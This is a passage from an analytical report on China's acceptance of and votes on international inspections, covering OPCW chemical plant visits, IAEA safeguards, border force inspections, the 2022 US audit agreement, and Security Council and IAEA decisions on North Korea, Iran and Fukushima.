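As long as Washington opposes a protocol, Beijing can support one with almost no consequences for itself. China's statements have become vaguer. Between 1998 and 2001 it took positions on containment levels, voluntary visits and export certificates. In 2025 Shen asked others for concrete proposals and did not say which visits China would accept.

Even so, China's support is probably more than posturing. It spent six years on the protocol before anyone knew that the United States would reject it, and it has filed the convention's voluntary annual reports since 1988. It has also changed its position on at least one part of the old dispute. It once wanted to abolish the Australia Group, but an undated page by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that it "keeps contacts and exchanges" with the group. The wider complaint remains, and Shen's statement still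 asked for more priority for peaceful trade and cooperation in biology.

The most plausible reading is that China wants a protocol that would bind the United States, ease trade in biotechnology, and make it hard for other countries to force inspections of Chinese laboratories. It may well have been willing to sign something close to Tóth's text in return for concessions on exports.

Commercial secrecy can't be the whole reason for China's caution. Chemical companies also have trade secrets, yet by the end of 2024 China had received 508 inspections of civilian chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than any other member, according to its State Council Information Office. However, those were routine inspections of declared plants, and China's main dispute over access in the biological talks concerned undeclared sites.

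## Where has China let foreign inspectors in, and on what terms?

China has admitted foreign inspectors much more often than its arguments over the test ban and the biological protocol would suggest. Most came to check chemical plants. Others accounted for nuclear material, inspected army units near the northern border or, in 2022, read the files of Chinese accounting firms. The terms ranged from access to sites on a list that China writes itself to nearly unrestricted access.

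### Inside the chemical plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), its staff first assess a government's declaration and then visit declared sites to check its accuracy.

The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, or *schedules*. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains ingredients with some civilian uses, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. A fourth category covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals using equipment that a government could convert to weapons work.

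A visit to a Schedule 2 plant in China follows the convention's verification annex.

1. The OPCW gives the government at least 48 hours' notice before its team reaches the plant. For Schedule 3 plants and the fourth group, the notice is five days.
2. The team enters China at an agreed point with approved equipment, and Chinese escorts accompany it. China can reject individual inspectors, but only in advance.
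3. Plant staff brief the team for up to three hours on the site and its safety rules.
4. The inspectors tour the plant and check whether the reactors, pipes and tanks fit the declared work. They compare production records with the declaration, look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals, and may interview staff in front of Chinese officials.
5. They may ask for a sample. Plant staff normally take it while the inspectors watch.
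6. Before leaving, the team goes through its preliminary findings with the hosts, who can comment on them.

The visit can last four days at a Schedule 2 plant and one day at the others. Inspectors therefore learn a good deal about what a factory makes and how much, but they rarely take samples away for analysis. *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, the Chinese government's yearly report on the convention, reports 36 inspections in China in 2015. Only one of the seven at Schedule 2 plants involved on-site sampling and analysis.

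China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, or about 25 a year since the convention took effect in April 1997. Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial sites, or about 18 a year. The 508 figure is consistent with OPCW records, since UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, reports that the OPCW marked its 500th industry inspection in China during 2024.

China's older figures are also consistent with a total of 508 industrial inspections by the end of 2024. China had counted 467 inspections of all kinds by the end of 2016, and 107 of those concerned chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. If nearly all the other 360 were industrial, China needed about 148 more over the next eight years. It reported 75 between 2018 and 2022, a period in which the pandemic disrupted travel. That leaves about 24 a year for 2017, 2023 and 2024, close to the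 28 it received in 2016. The yearly reports contain small errors. For example, the running total of inspections concerning Japanese weapons rose by seven in 2016, although China counted eleven that year.

China has received more inspections than any other member, but in 2016 inspectors visited a smaller share of its industrial sites than of those elsewhere. In 2015 it had a quarter of all the industrial facilities that members declared, according to the same yearly report. In 2016 the world total was 5,220 and the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections, according to *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*. At the same share, China had roughly 1,300 facilities. It had 28 inspections that year, so inspectors saw about 2 per cent of its sites, compared with more than 5 per cent in the rest of the world.

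The reason is a cap in the convention, not obstruction. A country can receive at most 20 visits a year to its Schedule 3 and fourth-group plants combined, however many it has. In 2016 China reached that limit, with seven visits to Schedule 3 plants and thirteen to fourth-group plants. The cap protects all large producers, especially the largest.

### Japanese weapons and Chinese complaints

Most of the 193 inspections outside civilian industry concern the large numbers of chemical weapons that Japanese troops left in China in 1945. China's State Council Information Office says these weapons have since poisoned more than 2,000 people. The convention requires Japan to pay for destroying them, and Japan has missed four deadlines. OPCW inspectors check the storage and destruction sites. In 2024, members of the organisation's Executive Council also visited the destruction plant at Haerbaling,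 in north-eastern China, where Chinese and Japanese officials briefed them (OPCW, 2024).

China's 2025 white paper calls on the OPCW to strengthen its "supervision, and verification" of the Japanese work. China is the injured party here and gains from having foreign witnesses, so more than a quarter of the 701 inspections are weak evidence of its willingness to expose its own activities.

China also had commercial reasons to accept the plant visits. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the convention, so staying out would have been awkward for China's growing chemical industry. That industry is now the world's largest, and China (2025) told the Executive Council that it pays over 20 per cent of the OPCW's budget.

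China's complaints about the system mostly reflect its experience of hosting inspections. In a paper for the convention's 2023 review conference, China (2023) said that during the pandemic it had opened five temporary entry points and admitted teams during public holidays. It asked for fewer repeat visits to plants that make certain flame retardants and related chemicals. These plants account for 60 to 70 per cent of all declared Schedule 2 facilities. It also wanted inspectors to have less "arbitrary discretion" in judging results, and members to approve any temporary measures that the OPCW's staff introduce.

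One Chinese request was that a plant should count as uninspected again once enough years have passed since its first visit. OPCW staff expected that within five to eight years only 30 countries, down from 50, would still have fourth-group plants that nobody had inspected. Because the selection favours uninspected plants, visits would concentrate on those 30, which presumably include China. The proposal would shift some of those visits to other countries, and it would also help inspectors by sending them back to plants that may have changed.

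### The inspection that nobody has requested

The convention's most demanding provision is the challenge inspection. In 1984 the United States proposed that inspectors should be able to go "anytime, anywhere", with no right of refusal. China and some other states thought such a right could be abused. By 1991 the United States had backed away from this proposal, partly because it did not want foreigners in its own secret facilities, and negotiators turned to managed access as a compromise.

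Under the final rules, the host has no right to refuse an inspection but has considerable control over what inspectors see. Inspectors can arrive in China with as little as 12 hours' notice. The host can propose a different boundary and take up to 108 hours after they enter the country to let them inside the one the accuser requested. There it may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. It may also limit the inspectors to a certain number of buildings of their choice. If it holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. The inspection ends after 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

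In the Chemical Weapons Convention, China accepted a voting rule that it later fought in the test ban talks. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the test ban, the accuser would need 30 votes out of 51 to start an inspection. China signed the chemical convention in January 1993, half a year before the *Yinhe* affair and a year before the test ban talks began. The affair may have hardened its position, though a nuclear test site is also far more sensitive than most places a chemical inspector would want to enter. China still ratified the chemical convention in 1997 with the voting rule unchanged.

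When it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, China declared that no member should abuse challenge inspections to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. In its *Position Paper* (2008) for the convention's second review conference, China asked members to try consultation and clarification "whenever possible" before requesting an inspection. It also wanted a penalty for abusive requests and complained that members had not settled what the penalty would be. The convention already let the Executive Council consider making an abusive requester pay some of the inspection's costs, so China was asking for a firmer version of an existing provision.

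No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, in China or anywhere else, even though the United States has publicly questioned whether China declared all its past chemical weapons work. A country that requests one has to reveal some of its evidence, and it risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host had several days to clean up. China's hundreds of routine inspections are good evidence that it will open declared factories on a few days' notice, but nobody knows how it would respond if a rival demanded entry to an undeclared military site.

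The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and forbids sending samples to laboratories abroad. Those exceptions would be hard to reconcile with the duty to admit a challenge inspection, and China could cite them if it ever wanted to refuse one.

### Nuclear sites of China's own choosing

In 1985 a Chinese delegate, Zhou Ping, surprised the IAEA's general conference by announcing that China would open some civilian nuclear sites to inspection "at an appropriate time". China was then the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that had opened none, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. The agency had just carried out its first such inspection in the Soviet Union.

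By 2020, the International Atomic Energy Agency had selected three facilities from China's list for inspection. Inspectors use the same accounting, seals and cameras there as elsewhere, but the three facilities include only one of China's more than 50 power reactors.

The short list is partly the agency's choice. Its inspectors look for countries diverting civilian material to a first bomb. China, like the other four nuclear powers, already has bombs, so the agency has little reason to spend much of its budget there. China can also take material out of safeguards. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the agency concluded in one annual statement that the safeguarded material in the five countries had stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn as their agreements allow, and reported no withdrawals from the selected facilities in France, Russia, Britain or the United States. China's absence from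 that list implies that it had withdrawn some. This was legal, but a state without nuclear weapons could not legally withdraw material for a weapons programme.

China's version of the Additional Protocol added reports but no visits by inspectors. *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Safeguards* (2010), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, nonetheless presents China's early adoption of the protocol as part of its support for the agency. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the United States was the first of the five nuclear powers to host a visit under the protocol, known as complementary access.

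No treaty required China to grant this access, and it would have lost little by refusing, mainly some respectability and perhaps some trade with suppliers who preferred their customers under inspection. Russia supplied the centrifuges for the enrichment plant on the list. China could use the access to show that it was a responsible nuclear power while giving up very little, and outsiders learn from it only that a few civilian sites are in order.

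### Soldiers on the northern border

The border agreements with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan opened Chinese military units to foreign inspection, which the chemical and nuclear arrangements were not designed to do. China and the Soviet Union fought along their border in 1969 and kept large armies there for the next two decades. In April 1990 they agreed on principles for reducing those forces. After the Soviet Union broke up, the talks resumed with the four successor states that border China, which negotiated as one side.

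The five presidents signed the first agreement in Shanghai on 26 April 1996. The agreement, reproduced in the United Nations' *Letter dated 13 May 1996* (1996), covers a zone 100 kilometres deep on each side of the border. By 15 December each year, the two sides tell each other how many troops and major weapons they will have there on 1 January. An exercise on the eastern part of the Russian-Chinese border may involve no more than 40,000 troops, and one further west no more than 4,000 troops or 50 tanks. A side that exercises with 35,000 troops or more must invite observers, but the other side may send only six, and they must follow the host's rules on where they go.

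Under this first agreement, neither side had to allow a visit to investigate a suspicion. If one side doubted the other's compliance, it could ask for an explanation and expect a reply within seven days, or two in an emergency. If it was still not satisfied, the suspected side could invite it to visit the area "at its own discretion".

The second agreement, signed in Moscow on 24 April 1997, set ceilings and created a right to inspect. Each ceiling covers a whole side, so the four former Soviet states share theirs. The ceiling figures come from a copy of the agreement on the Kazakh legal site zakonpravo.kz, titled *The ratification of the agreement between the Republic of Kazakhstan*.

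| Forces within 100 km of the border | Eastern sector | Western sector | Total for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, air force and air defence aviation personnel | 119,400 | 11,000 | 130,400 |
| Border troops | 38,500 | 16,500 | 55,000 |
| Tanks | 3,810 | 90 | 3,900 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 5,670 | 220 | 5,890 |
| Artillery systems | 4,510 | 30 | 4,540 |
| Tactical missile launchers | 96 | 0 | 96 |
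| Combat aircraft | 290 | 0 | 290 |
| Combat helicopters | 434 | 0 | 434 |

These limits are generous. The Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas*, puts the planned cut in Russian forces in the zone at only 15 per cent. Neither side had to reduce troops stationed farther back.

Each side may inspect the other up to three times a year while the cuts are under way, and afterwards up to twice a year in each sector. The host may postpone an inspection only because of events beyond its control (*force majeure*). A joint control group handles disputes. The agreement's original term ran until the end of 2020, and it renews automatically for five years at a time unless a side objects.

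Russia and China carried out a trial inspection in October 1999 in Primorye, the Russian region around Vladivostok. It covered some ground troops, air force and border service facilities, according to a Russian foreign ministry briefing in FAS's *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas News*. Inspections have continued since, or at least resumed often. Xinhua's *China completes border disarmament inspections with four countries* (2017) reported that China and a joint team from the other four countries inspected each other's border forces in August 2017. The joint control group met in Kyrgyzstan in June 2025, and the Russian embassy there said that troop levels were below the limits and the year's inspections were on schedule, according to CentralasianLIGHT's *China and 4 Neigboring Countries Reaffirm Military Trust at Border Security Meeting* (2025). On 2 and 3 June 2026 a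 Chinese military team visited several Russian bases, including an air defence missile unit, according to Shi's *Chinese military team inspects Russian bases as Putin hails 'natural allies'*.

China has therefore accepted for more than two decades that officers from neighbouring armies have the right to enter its bases. The steps toward this arrangement also match Gallagher's account of how Chinese officials expect trust to develop. The two governments agreed on principles in 1990, on data exchange and voluntary visits in 1996, and on binding inspections in 1997.

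The agreement does not cover strategic missile forces, long-range aviation or the navy, Russian experts said when the leaders signed it (Business Standard, 1997). It also names two "sensitive" areas, around Khabarovsk and Vladivostok, where inspectors may not examine forces outside the agreement's limits. Both are in Russia, whose main Far Eastern cities and railway lie near the border. China's capital and main naval bases are far outside the zone, so China had less to hide there and probably got the better deal.

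The two sides also keep the data secret from everyone else. Outsiders can find out that inspections take place and that the participants praise them, but not how many tanks an inspector counted or whether anyone has ever complained. China and Russia have grown much closer since the 1990s, so neither has much reason to embarrass the other in public.

### Audit papers under threat of delisting

Outside arms control, China reached an agreement with American audit regulators in 2022 on a U.S. demand it had rejected for over a decade, citing sovereignty and secrecy.

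After the Enron fraud, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed on American exchanges. Its inspectors read *working papers*, the auditors' records of what they checked and how. China would not let the board inspect audit firms in mainland China or see Hong Kong firms' papers on their mainland clients. It argued that the papers might contain state secrets, and a law that took effect in March 2020 barred foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly on Chinese territory. A 2013 agreement on sharing documents in investigations had not led to regular inspections.

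In April 2020 the Chinese coffee chain Luckin, whose shares traded in New York, admitted that staff had fabricated about 300 million dollars in sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required American exchanges to stop trading a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could not inspect the company's auditor for three years running. More than 200 Chinese companies were at risk of losing their listings.

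China began to relax its position in April 2022, when its securities regulator proposed dropping a rule that Chinese officials must lead any on-site inspection of these papers. In August five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would voluntarily leave the New York exchange. Two weeks later, on 26 August, the two governments' regulators signed an agreement.

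The board said it alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect. Its inspectors could see complete, unredacted working papers, interview staff, and pass information to the US securities regulator. They could view certain sensitive items, such as personal data, but not copy them. Chinese officials would help arrange the interviews and take part in them. China's securities regulator emphasised that the agreement was reciprocal, because it also let Chinese regulators inspect audit firms in the United States.

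More than 30 of the board's staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, inspecting eight audits by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. On 15 December 2022 the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. The following May, it reported serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits. The board must reassess its access regularly, so the threat of delisting remains.

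China signed this audit agreement when its relations with the United States were poor. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022, China cancelled military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change, but the audit negotiations continued. This suggests that Beijing does not always need good relations before it will discuss access. In this case, a deadline was approaching and money was at stake.

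The case also suggests that China's objections on grounds of state secrecy can be negotiable. China apparently decided that it could keep secrets out of the audit papers, or that access to American investors mattered more than protecting any secrets they contained. The departure of the five state companies is consistent with this. It put their future audits, which would have been among the most politically sensitive, out of American regulators' reach before inspectors arrived, though regulators could still ask about past audits.

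### What the cases have in common

| | Chemical plants | Nuclear safeguards | Northern border | Audit papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | OPCW staff | IAEA staff | Military teams from the other side | American audit regulator |
| Is it reciprocal? | Yes, all members accept the same duties | Loosely; the other nuclear powers made their own offers | Yes, with equal ceilings and quotas | On paper |
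| What inspectors see | Production, equipment and records at declared plants | Civilian nuclear material at three facilities | Troops and weapons within 100 km of the border | Auditors' complete files on companies listed in America |
| Cost to China of refusing | Trade restrictions; no inspections of Japanese weapons | Little beyond reputation | Continued military tension and expense on a long border | Loss of American listings for more than 200 companies |
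| Main curbs on access | Short visits, yearly limits, managed access | China writes the list and can withdraw material | Fixed quotas; strategic forces excluded; data kept secret | Some items to view only; Chinese officials attend interviews |

Five conditions recur across these cases, though not all of them hold every time.

1. China agreed to written terms before anyone arrived. This is true of all four cases, including the audit deal, which China signed under pressure. By contrast, it refused the second phase of the WHO study in Wuhan, whose terms others had drawn up.
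2. The other side accepted comparable duties, at least formally. The American audit firms that China may now inspect are of little interest to it, but Beijing still made a point of the right.
3. The terms allowed China to protect things the inspectors didn't need to see. The protection is strongest under the nuclear agreement and weakest in the audit deal.
4. Nuclear weapons and the forces that carry them stayed outside. There is no exception to this among the four cases.
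5. China gained something specific, or would have lost something specific by refusing. The nuclear agreement is the weakest example.

China has not always required inspectors to be neutral, although its behaviour in the test ban talks would suggest otherwise. It has admitted neighbouring armies to its bases and American regulators to its companies' accounts. But no inspectors from a rival power examined Chinese forces under a binding agreement in these cases. By the time the border inspections began, Russia was no longer the rival it had been, and the American regulators were inspecting companies, not forces.

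These conditions come only from cases in which China agreed to inspections, so they may not be enough to secure its agreement. The test ban treaty meets most of them but carries no penalty for staying out, and China has not ratified it. Among the four cases, China gave the least access in nuclear safeguards, where it had the least to lose by refusing, and the freest access to files where the threatened loss was largest and had a set date. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the files were commercial. On this evidence, though, the penalty for refusing seems to have mattered more to Beijing than which organisation or country sent the inspectors.

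## Why does China back intrusive inspection of Iran and North Korea?

China has often voted to make other countries open their nuclear sites to inspectors, though the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't oblige it to open its own. It also helped negotiate the 2015 Iran deal, which set up one of the most intrusive inspection systems any country has accepted. But it voted against inspectors' demands on North Korea in 1993 and has voted against their demands on Iran since 2020.

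| Date | Decision | China's vote |
|---|---|---|
| April 1993 | IAEA board reports North Korea to the UN Security Council | Against |
| May 1993 | Council calls on North Korea to comply | Abstained |
| February 2003 | IAEA board reports North Korea again | For |
| February 2006 | IAEA board reports Iran to the Council | For |
| 2006–2010 | Six Council resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme | For all six |
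| 2006–2017 | Council sanctions on North Korea | For every resolution |
| July 2015 | Council endorses the Iran deal | For |
| June 2020 | IAEA board calls on Iran to open two suspect sites | Against |
| May 2022 | Council considers tougher sanctions on North Korea | Veto |
| March 2024 | Council considers renewing its expert panel on North Korea | Abstained; Russia vetoed |
| June 2025 | IAEA board finds Iran in breach | Against |
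| September 2026 | IAEA board reports Iran to the Council | Against |
| September 2026 | Council considers renewing its expert panel on Iran | Veto |

### Two waste sites, 1993

Soon after North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, IAEA samples suggested that it had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. American satellite photographs pointed to two undeclared waste sites. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA asked for a *special inspection* of both, an extra visit it may request when routine ones don't allow it to reach a conclusion. North Korea said the sites were military. The IAEA offered to consider arrangements to protect any military aspects, but North Korea still refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

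On 1 April the IAEA's board voted to report the refusal to the Security Council, with only China and Libya against, according to The Independent. China could have vetoed the Council resolution that followed, but it abstained, and the resolution passed by 13 votes to none (United Nations, 1993). The resolution did not mention sanctions, which China opposed, and The Independent reported that Beijing was worried about setting a precedent.

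The special inspection never took place. A 1994 deal between Washington and Pyongyang postponed it for years and then collapsed. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, and this time China voted with the majority to report North Korea to the UN Security Council.

### Searching cargo without using force

North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006, and within a week the Security Council unanimously called on states to inspect cargo going to and from the country. China voted for the resolution, but its ambassador, Wang Guangya, said right after the vote that China did not approve of such inspections. China and Russia had also made sure that the resolution invoked only Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions but not military action.

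After North Korea's second nuclear test, in 2009, the Security Council set rules for searching ships at sea. A state that suspects a ship of carrying banned goods may search it on the high seas if the country whose flag it flies agrees. If that country refuses, it must send the ship to a suitable port, where local officials search it. Navies may not board by force. China's ambassador, Zhang Yesui, insisted that nobody should use or threaten force under any circumstances.

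That June an American destroyer followed the North Korean freighter *Kang Nam 1* for days without boarding it, and the ship eventually turned back. The rules would have suited China in 1993, when the US Navy shadowed the *Yinhe*.

In 2016 the Council went further and required every state to search all North Korean cargo passing through its territory. This mattered most for China, which handles about nine tenths of North Korea's trade. But Chinese customs officers would do the searches in Chinese ports, so China could support the rule without admitting foreign inspectors. In 2017 the United States proposed letting navies use "all necessary measures" to stop certain ships. China and Russia had this removed, and the text still required the flag state's consent.

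### The plan that failed in Beijing, 2008

From 2003 China hosted six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme with North Korea, the United States, Russia, Japan and South Korea. In 2005 North Korea promised to give up its weapons and nuclear programmes. In June 2008 it gave China, as chairman, a declaration of its nuclear work, which then needed checking.

In July the six governments agreed that verification would include visits to facilities, reviews of documents and interviews with technical staff. Any other method, including sampling, would need the agreement of all six, so North Korea could veto it. Sampling mattered most because samples from the waste and the reactor could show how much plutonium North Korea had really made, as they had begun to do in 1992.

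The United States believed that North Korea had orally accepted sampling in October, and removed the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. North Korea then said it had agreed only to the three methods on the July list. In December China circulated a draft verification plan, but the talks ended without an agreed text because North Korea would not put sampling in writing. The talks have not resumed.

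China probably did want a plan, since it had spent five years on the talks. But it didn't visibly use its great economic leverage over North Korea to secure sampling.

### The panel that watched the sanctions

A UN panel of experts spent 15 years investigating breaches of sanctions on North Korea. It had no right to enter any country's territory, and relied on satellite images, shipping data and what governments told it. Its reports embarrassed China, for example by tracing North Korean coal ships to waters off the Chinese port of Ningbo-Zhoushan.

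Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, by which time it was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine. China abstained and defended Russia's proposal to put an expiry date on the sanctions. A Chinese vote in favour would not have saved the panel, so we can infer little from the abstention except that Beijing was unwilling to oppose Moscow over it. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up their own monitoring team outside the UN.

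### The access Iran accepted in 2015

China voted for all six resolutions the Security Council passed on Iran's nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010. The last of them ordered Iran to give the IAEA access without delay to any sites, equipment, people and documents it asked for. China bargained to protect its energy business with Iran. Like the resolutions on North Korea, those on Iran did not authorise force.

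China, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union then negotiated the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with Iran. Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment, the process that turns uranium into reactor fuel or, at higher levels, bomb material. Instruments at its main enrichment plant would measure the enrichment level continuously, electronic seals would report to the IAEA, and inspectors could enter every day. For 20 years the agency would also monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts, and for 25 years the supply of uranium ore concentrate, to make it harder for Iran to equip a secret plant.

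Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, with its visits to undeclared places. If Iran resisted one, a special procedure applied.

1. The IAEA tells Iran what worries it about a site and asks for an explanation.
2. If the answer is unsatisfactory, it asks for access and gives its reasons in writing. Iran may propose another way to settle the question.
3. If they have not agreed within 14 days, a commission of the eight parties takes up the dispute. It has seven days, and five votes are enough to decide what Iran must do.
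4. Iran has three days to comply.

The whole process could take 24 days from the request for access. Traces of uranium would probably survive a clean-up in that time, but a government could easily remove computers or equipment for testing a bomb's non-nuclear parts.

The voting rule is surprising given how China had bargained over the test ban. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU held five of the eight votes, so they could have ordered an inspection over the objections of China, Russia and Iran. China accepted this rule for inspections in another country, but Iran had accepted it too, and China had little reason to insist on a stricter rule than the state that would host the inspectors.

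President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. That left four Western votes, one short of the five required, so any order would have needed China's or Russia's vote.

### Rebuilding the Arak reactor

China had a practical job under the deal. Iran was building a reactor at Arak that could have produced roughly enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. Iran removed the reactor's core vessel and filled it with concrete, and China and the United States jointly led a group to help Iran build a smaller reactor that would produce far less plutonium. A Chinese company signed a contract for design work in April 2017. After Trump withdrew from the deal, Britain replaced the United States as China's co-leader.

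China's help in redesigning Iran's Arak reactor made inspection easier, because a reactor that makes little plutonium needs less monitoring than one that could make enough for a bomb every year. The project also gave China's nuclear industry work and Beijing credit for solving a problem. The new reactor was still unfinished when Israel bombed the site in June 2025.

### The return of sanctions, and a war

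Under the deal's *snapback* clause, if a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could block that vote with a veto. By voting for the deal in 2015, China therefore gave up the ability to use its own veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause in August 2025. China and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted and then proposed a six-month delay, but both attempts failed. China says the sanctions are still lifted. According to China Daily's *China explains veto on Iran sanctions panel at UN General Assembly* (2026), China's deputy ambassador to the UN, Sun Lei, called the procedure "flawed both legally and procedurally" and said the three European countries had broken their own commitments and not exhausted the deal's dispute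 process. The United States and the European countries say the sanctions returned automatically, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

China has a fair political complaint, since the United States broke the deal first. But although snapback was written so that nobody could veto it, China could still veto the renewal of the expert panel that would monitor the restored sanctions. China and Russia did so on 17 September 2026, in a vote of 11 in favour, two against and two abstentions, according to China Daily's *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN* (2026). JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* reported that the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, pointed out that both countries had supported nuclear measures against Iran in the past, and said that Washington would form its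 own panel.

China objected to the inspectors' demands even before the snapback dispute. In June 2020 it voted against an IAEA board resolution asking Iran to open two suspect sites. The agency's suspicions came partly from documents that Israeli agents had taken from Tehran, the kind of evidence that China had tried to keep out of the test ban treaty. Iran let the inspectors in a few months later.

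On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*. Israel and the United States attacked again in February 2026. Since the first strikes, Iran has allowed some visits to undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power reactor, but none to the bombed ones.

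Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the type used in uranium bombs. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about 25 kg of it, so by that measure Iran had enough for ten. It is unclear how much survived.

In June 2026 the IAEA board told Iran to declare what was left and let inspectors check it. China voted against the demand. Its ambassador, Li Song, said the strikes were "the fundamental reason" why cooperation had stopped, and that a solution lay in diplomacy and cooperation on safeguards within the IAEA, according to Xinhua's *Political confrontation cannot solve Iranian nuclear issue* (2026). On 9 September the board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. China,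 Russia and Iran said that this "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In October China and Russia voted against holding a Council meeting on the referral, the Lebanese news site Al-Ahed reported, but they lost because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes.

On 18 November the three governments said inspections could fully resume only after the aggression had stopped, all threats had ended and Iran had "credible assurances" that neither would recur, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*. Al-Manar is Hezbollah's broadcaster, and its report is based on Iranian media. A week later China's ambassador in Tehran, Cong Peiwu, again called the attacks the main obstacle to inspections, according to Tehran Times' *US-Israeli attacks have hampered Iran-IAEA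 cooperation*.

Part of this argument is hard to dispute, because inspectors can't work safely in a place that may be bombed, and a government under attack has good reason to fear that a report on its surviving uranium will help its attackers find it. But China voted against the finding of breach before the bombing began, so the bombing can't explain that vote. And no American or Israeli government could prove that it would never threaten Iran again, so Tehran could use the third condition to justify refusal indefinitely.

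### Duty, fear, Washington or convenience?

China cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as its reason. Sun told the General Assembly that Iran, as a state without nuclear weapons, should keep its commitment not to develop them. But China's votes do not follow breaches of the treaty, so treaty duty does not decide them. North Korea was as clearly obliged to admit inspectors in 1993 as in 2003, yet China voted against enforcing that duty the first time. Since 2020, Iran has become less open, while China has become less willing to press it.

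Fear of nuclear neighbours explains more of China's policy on North Korea. A North Korean bomb gives Japan and South Korea a reason to want their own and gives the United States a reason to put missile defences nearby. But war or collapse in North Korea would be worse for Beijing, since it could send refugees into China and bring American troops up to the border. A government with both fears would vote for sanctions after each test and oppose the use of force, as China did until 2017. These fears don't explain why China stopped supporting new sanctions while North Korea's arsenal was growing. They also have less to do with Iran, which is far away and sells most of its exported oil to China.

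China's relations with Washington best fit the timing of its votes. Its votes for pressure on both countries fall between 2003 and 2017, when it usually had something to gain from American goodwill. In 2017, for instance, Trump publicly offered China a better trade deal if it helped with North Korea. The trade war began in 2018, and China has since opposed or abstained on every contested measure in the table. But Trump also left the Iran deal in 2018, so resentment over the broken deal could explain why China's votes on Iran changed around then.

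Inspections are also easier to support when they fall on another country, and China risked none of its own secrets when it voted to open Iran's sites. Its support still had consequences at home, because Chinese companies lost trade and UN experts examined Chinese ports and ships. The low risk to its own secrets can explain why China would accept more intrusion in Iran than at home, but not why its votes changed, since the inspections fell on other countries throughout.

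China's opposition to inspections that might lead to military action has barely changed since 1993. The clearest case is Iraq, where China voted in November 2002 to give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to any site, including presidential palaces. China, France and Russia declared that the resolution did not automatically authorise force, and early in 2003 they wanted to give the inspectors more time. China supported about the most intrusive inspections in the UN's history when they looked like the alternative to an American invasion. Li has cited the bombing of Iran, which began the day after a vote on inspections, as evidence for China's view.

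Good relations with Washington probably make China more willing to put pressure on a third country, while American threats of force probably make it less willing.

### Sampling the water at Fukushima

China has also demanded access to a site in Japan, a close American ally. In August 2023 Japan began releasing treated water from the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant into the sea, under a plan that the IAEA had judged to meet international safety standards. China banned all Japanese seafood the same day and demanded independent monitoring. It complained that the IAEA had relied on samples that Japan collected, although chemical inspectors in China also usually rely on the host's staff to collect samples.

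In September 2024 the two governments announced that China and other countries could take their own samples within an IAEA framework. Chinese scientists collected seawater that October and sampled water at the plant before its release the following February. They found nothing abnormal, and in June 2025 China reopened its market to seafood from 37 of Japan's 47 prefectures. It closed the market again in November, after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. Beijing reportedly told Tokyo that the water needed more monitoring.

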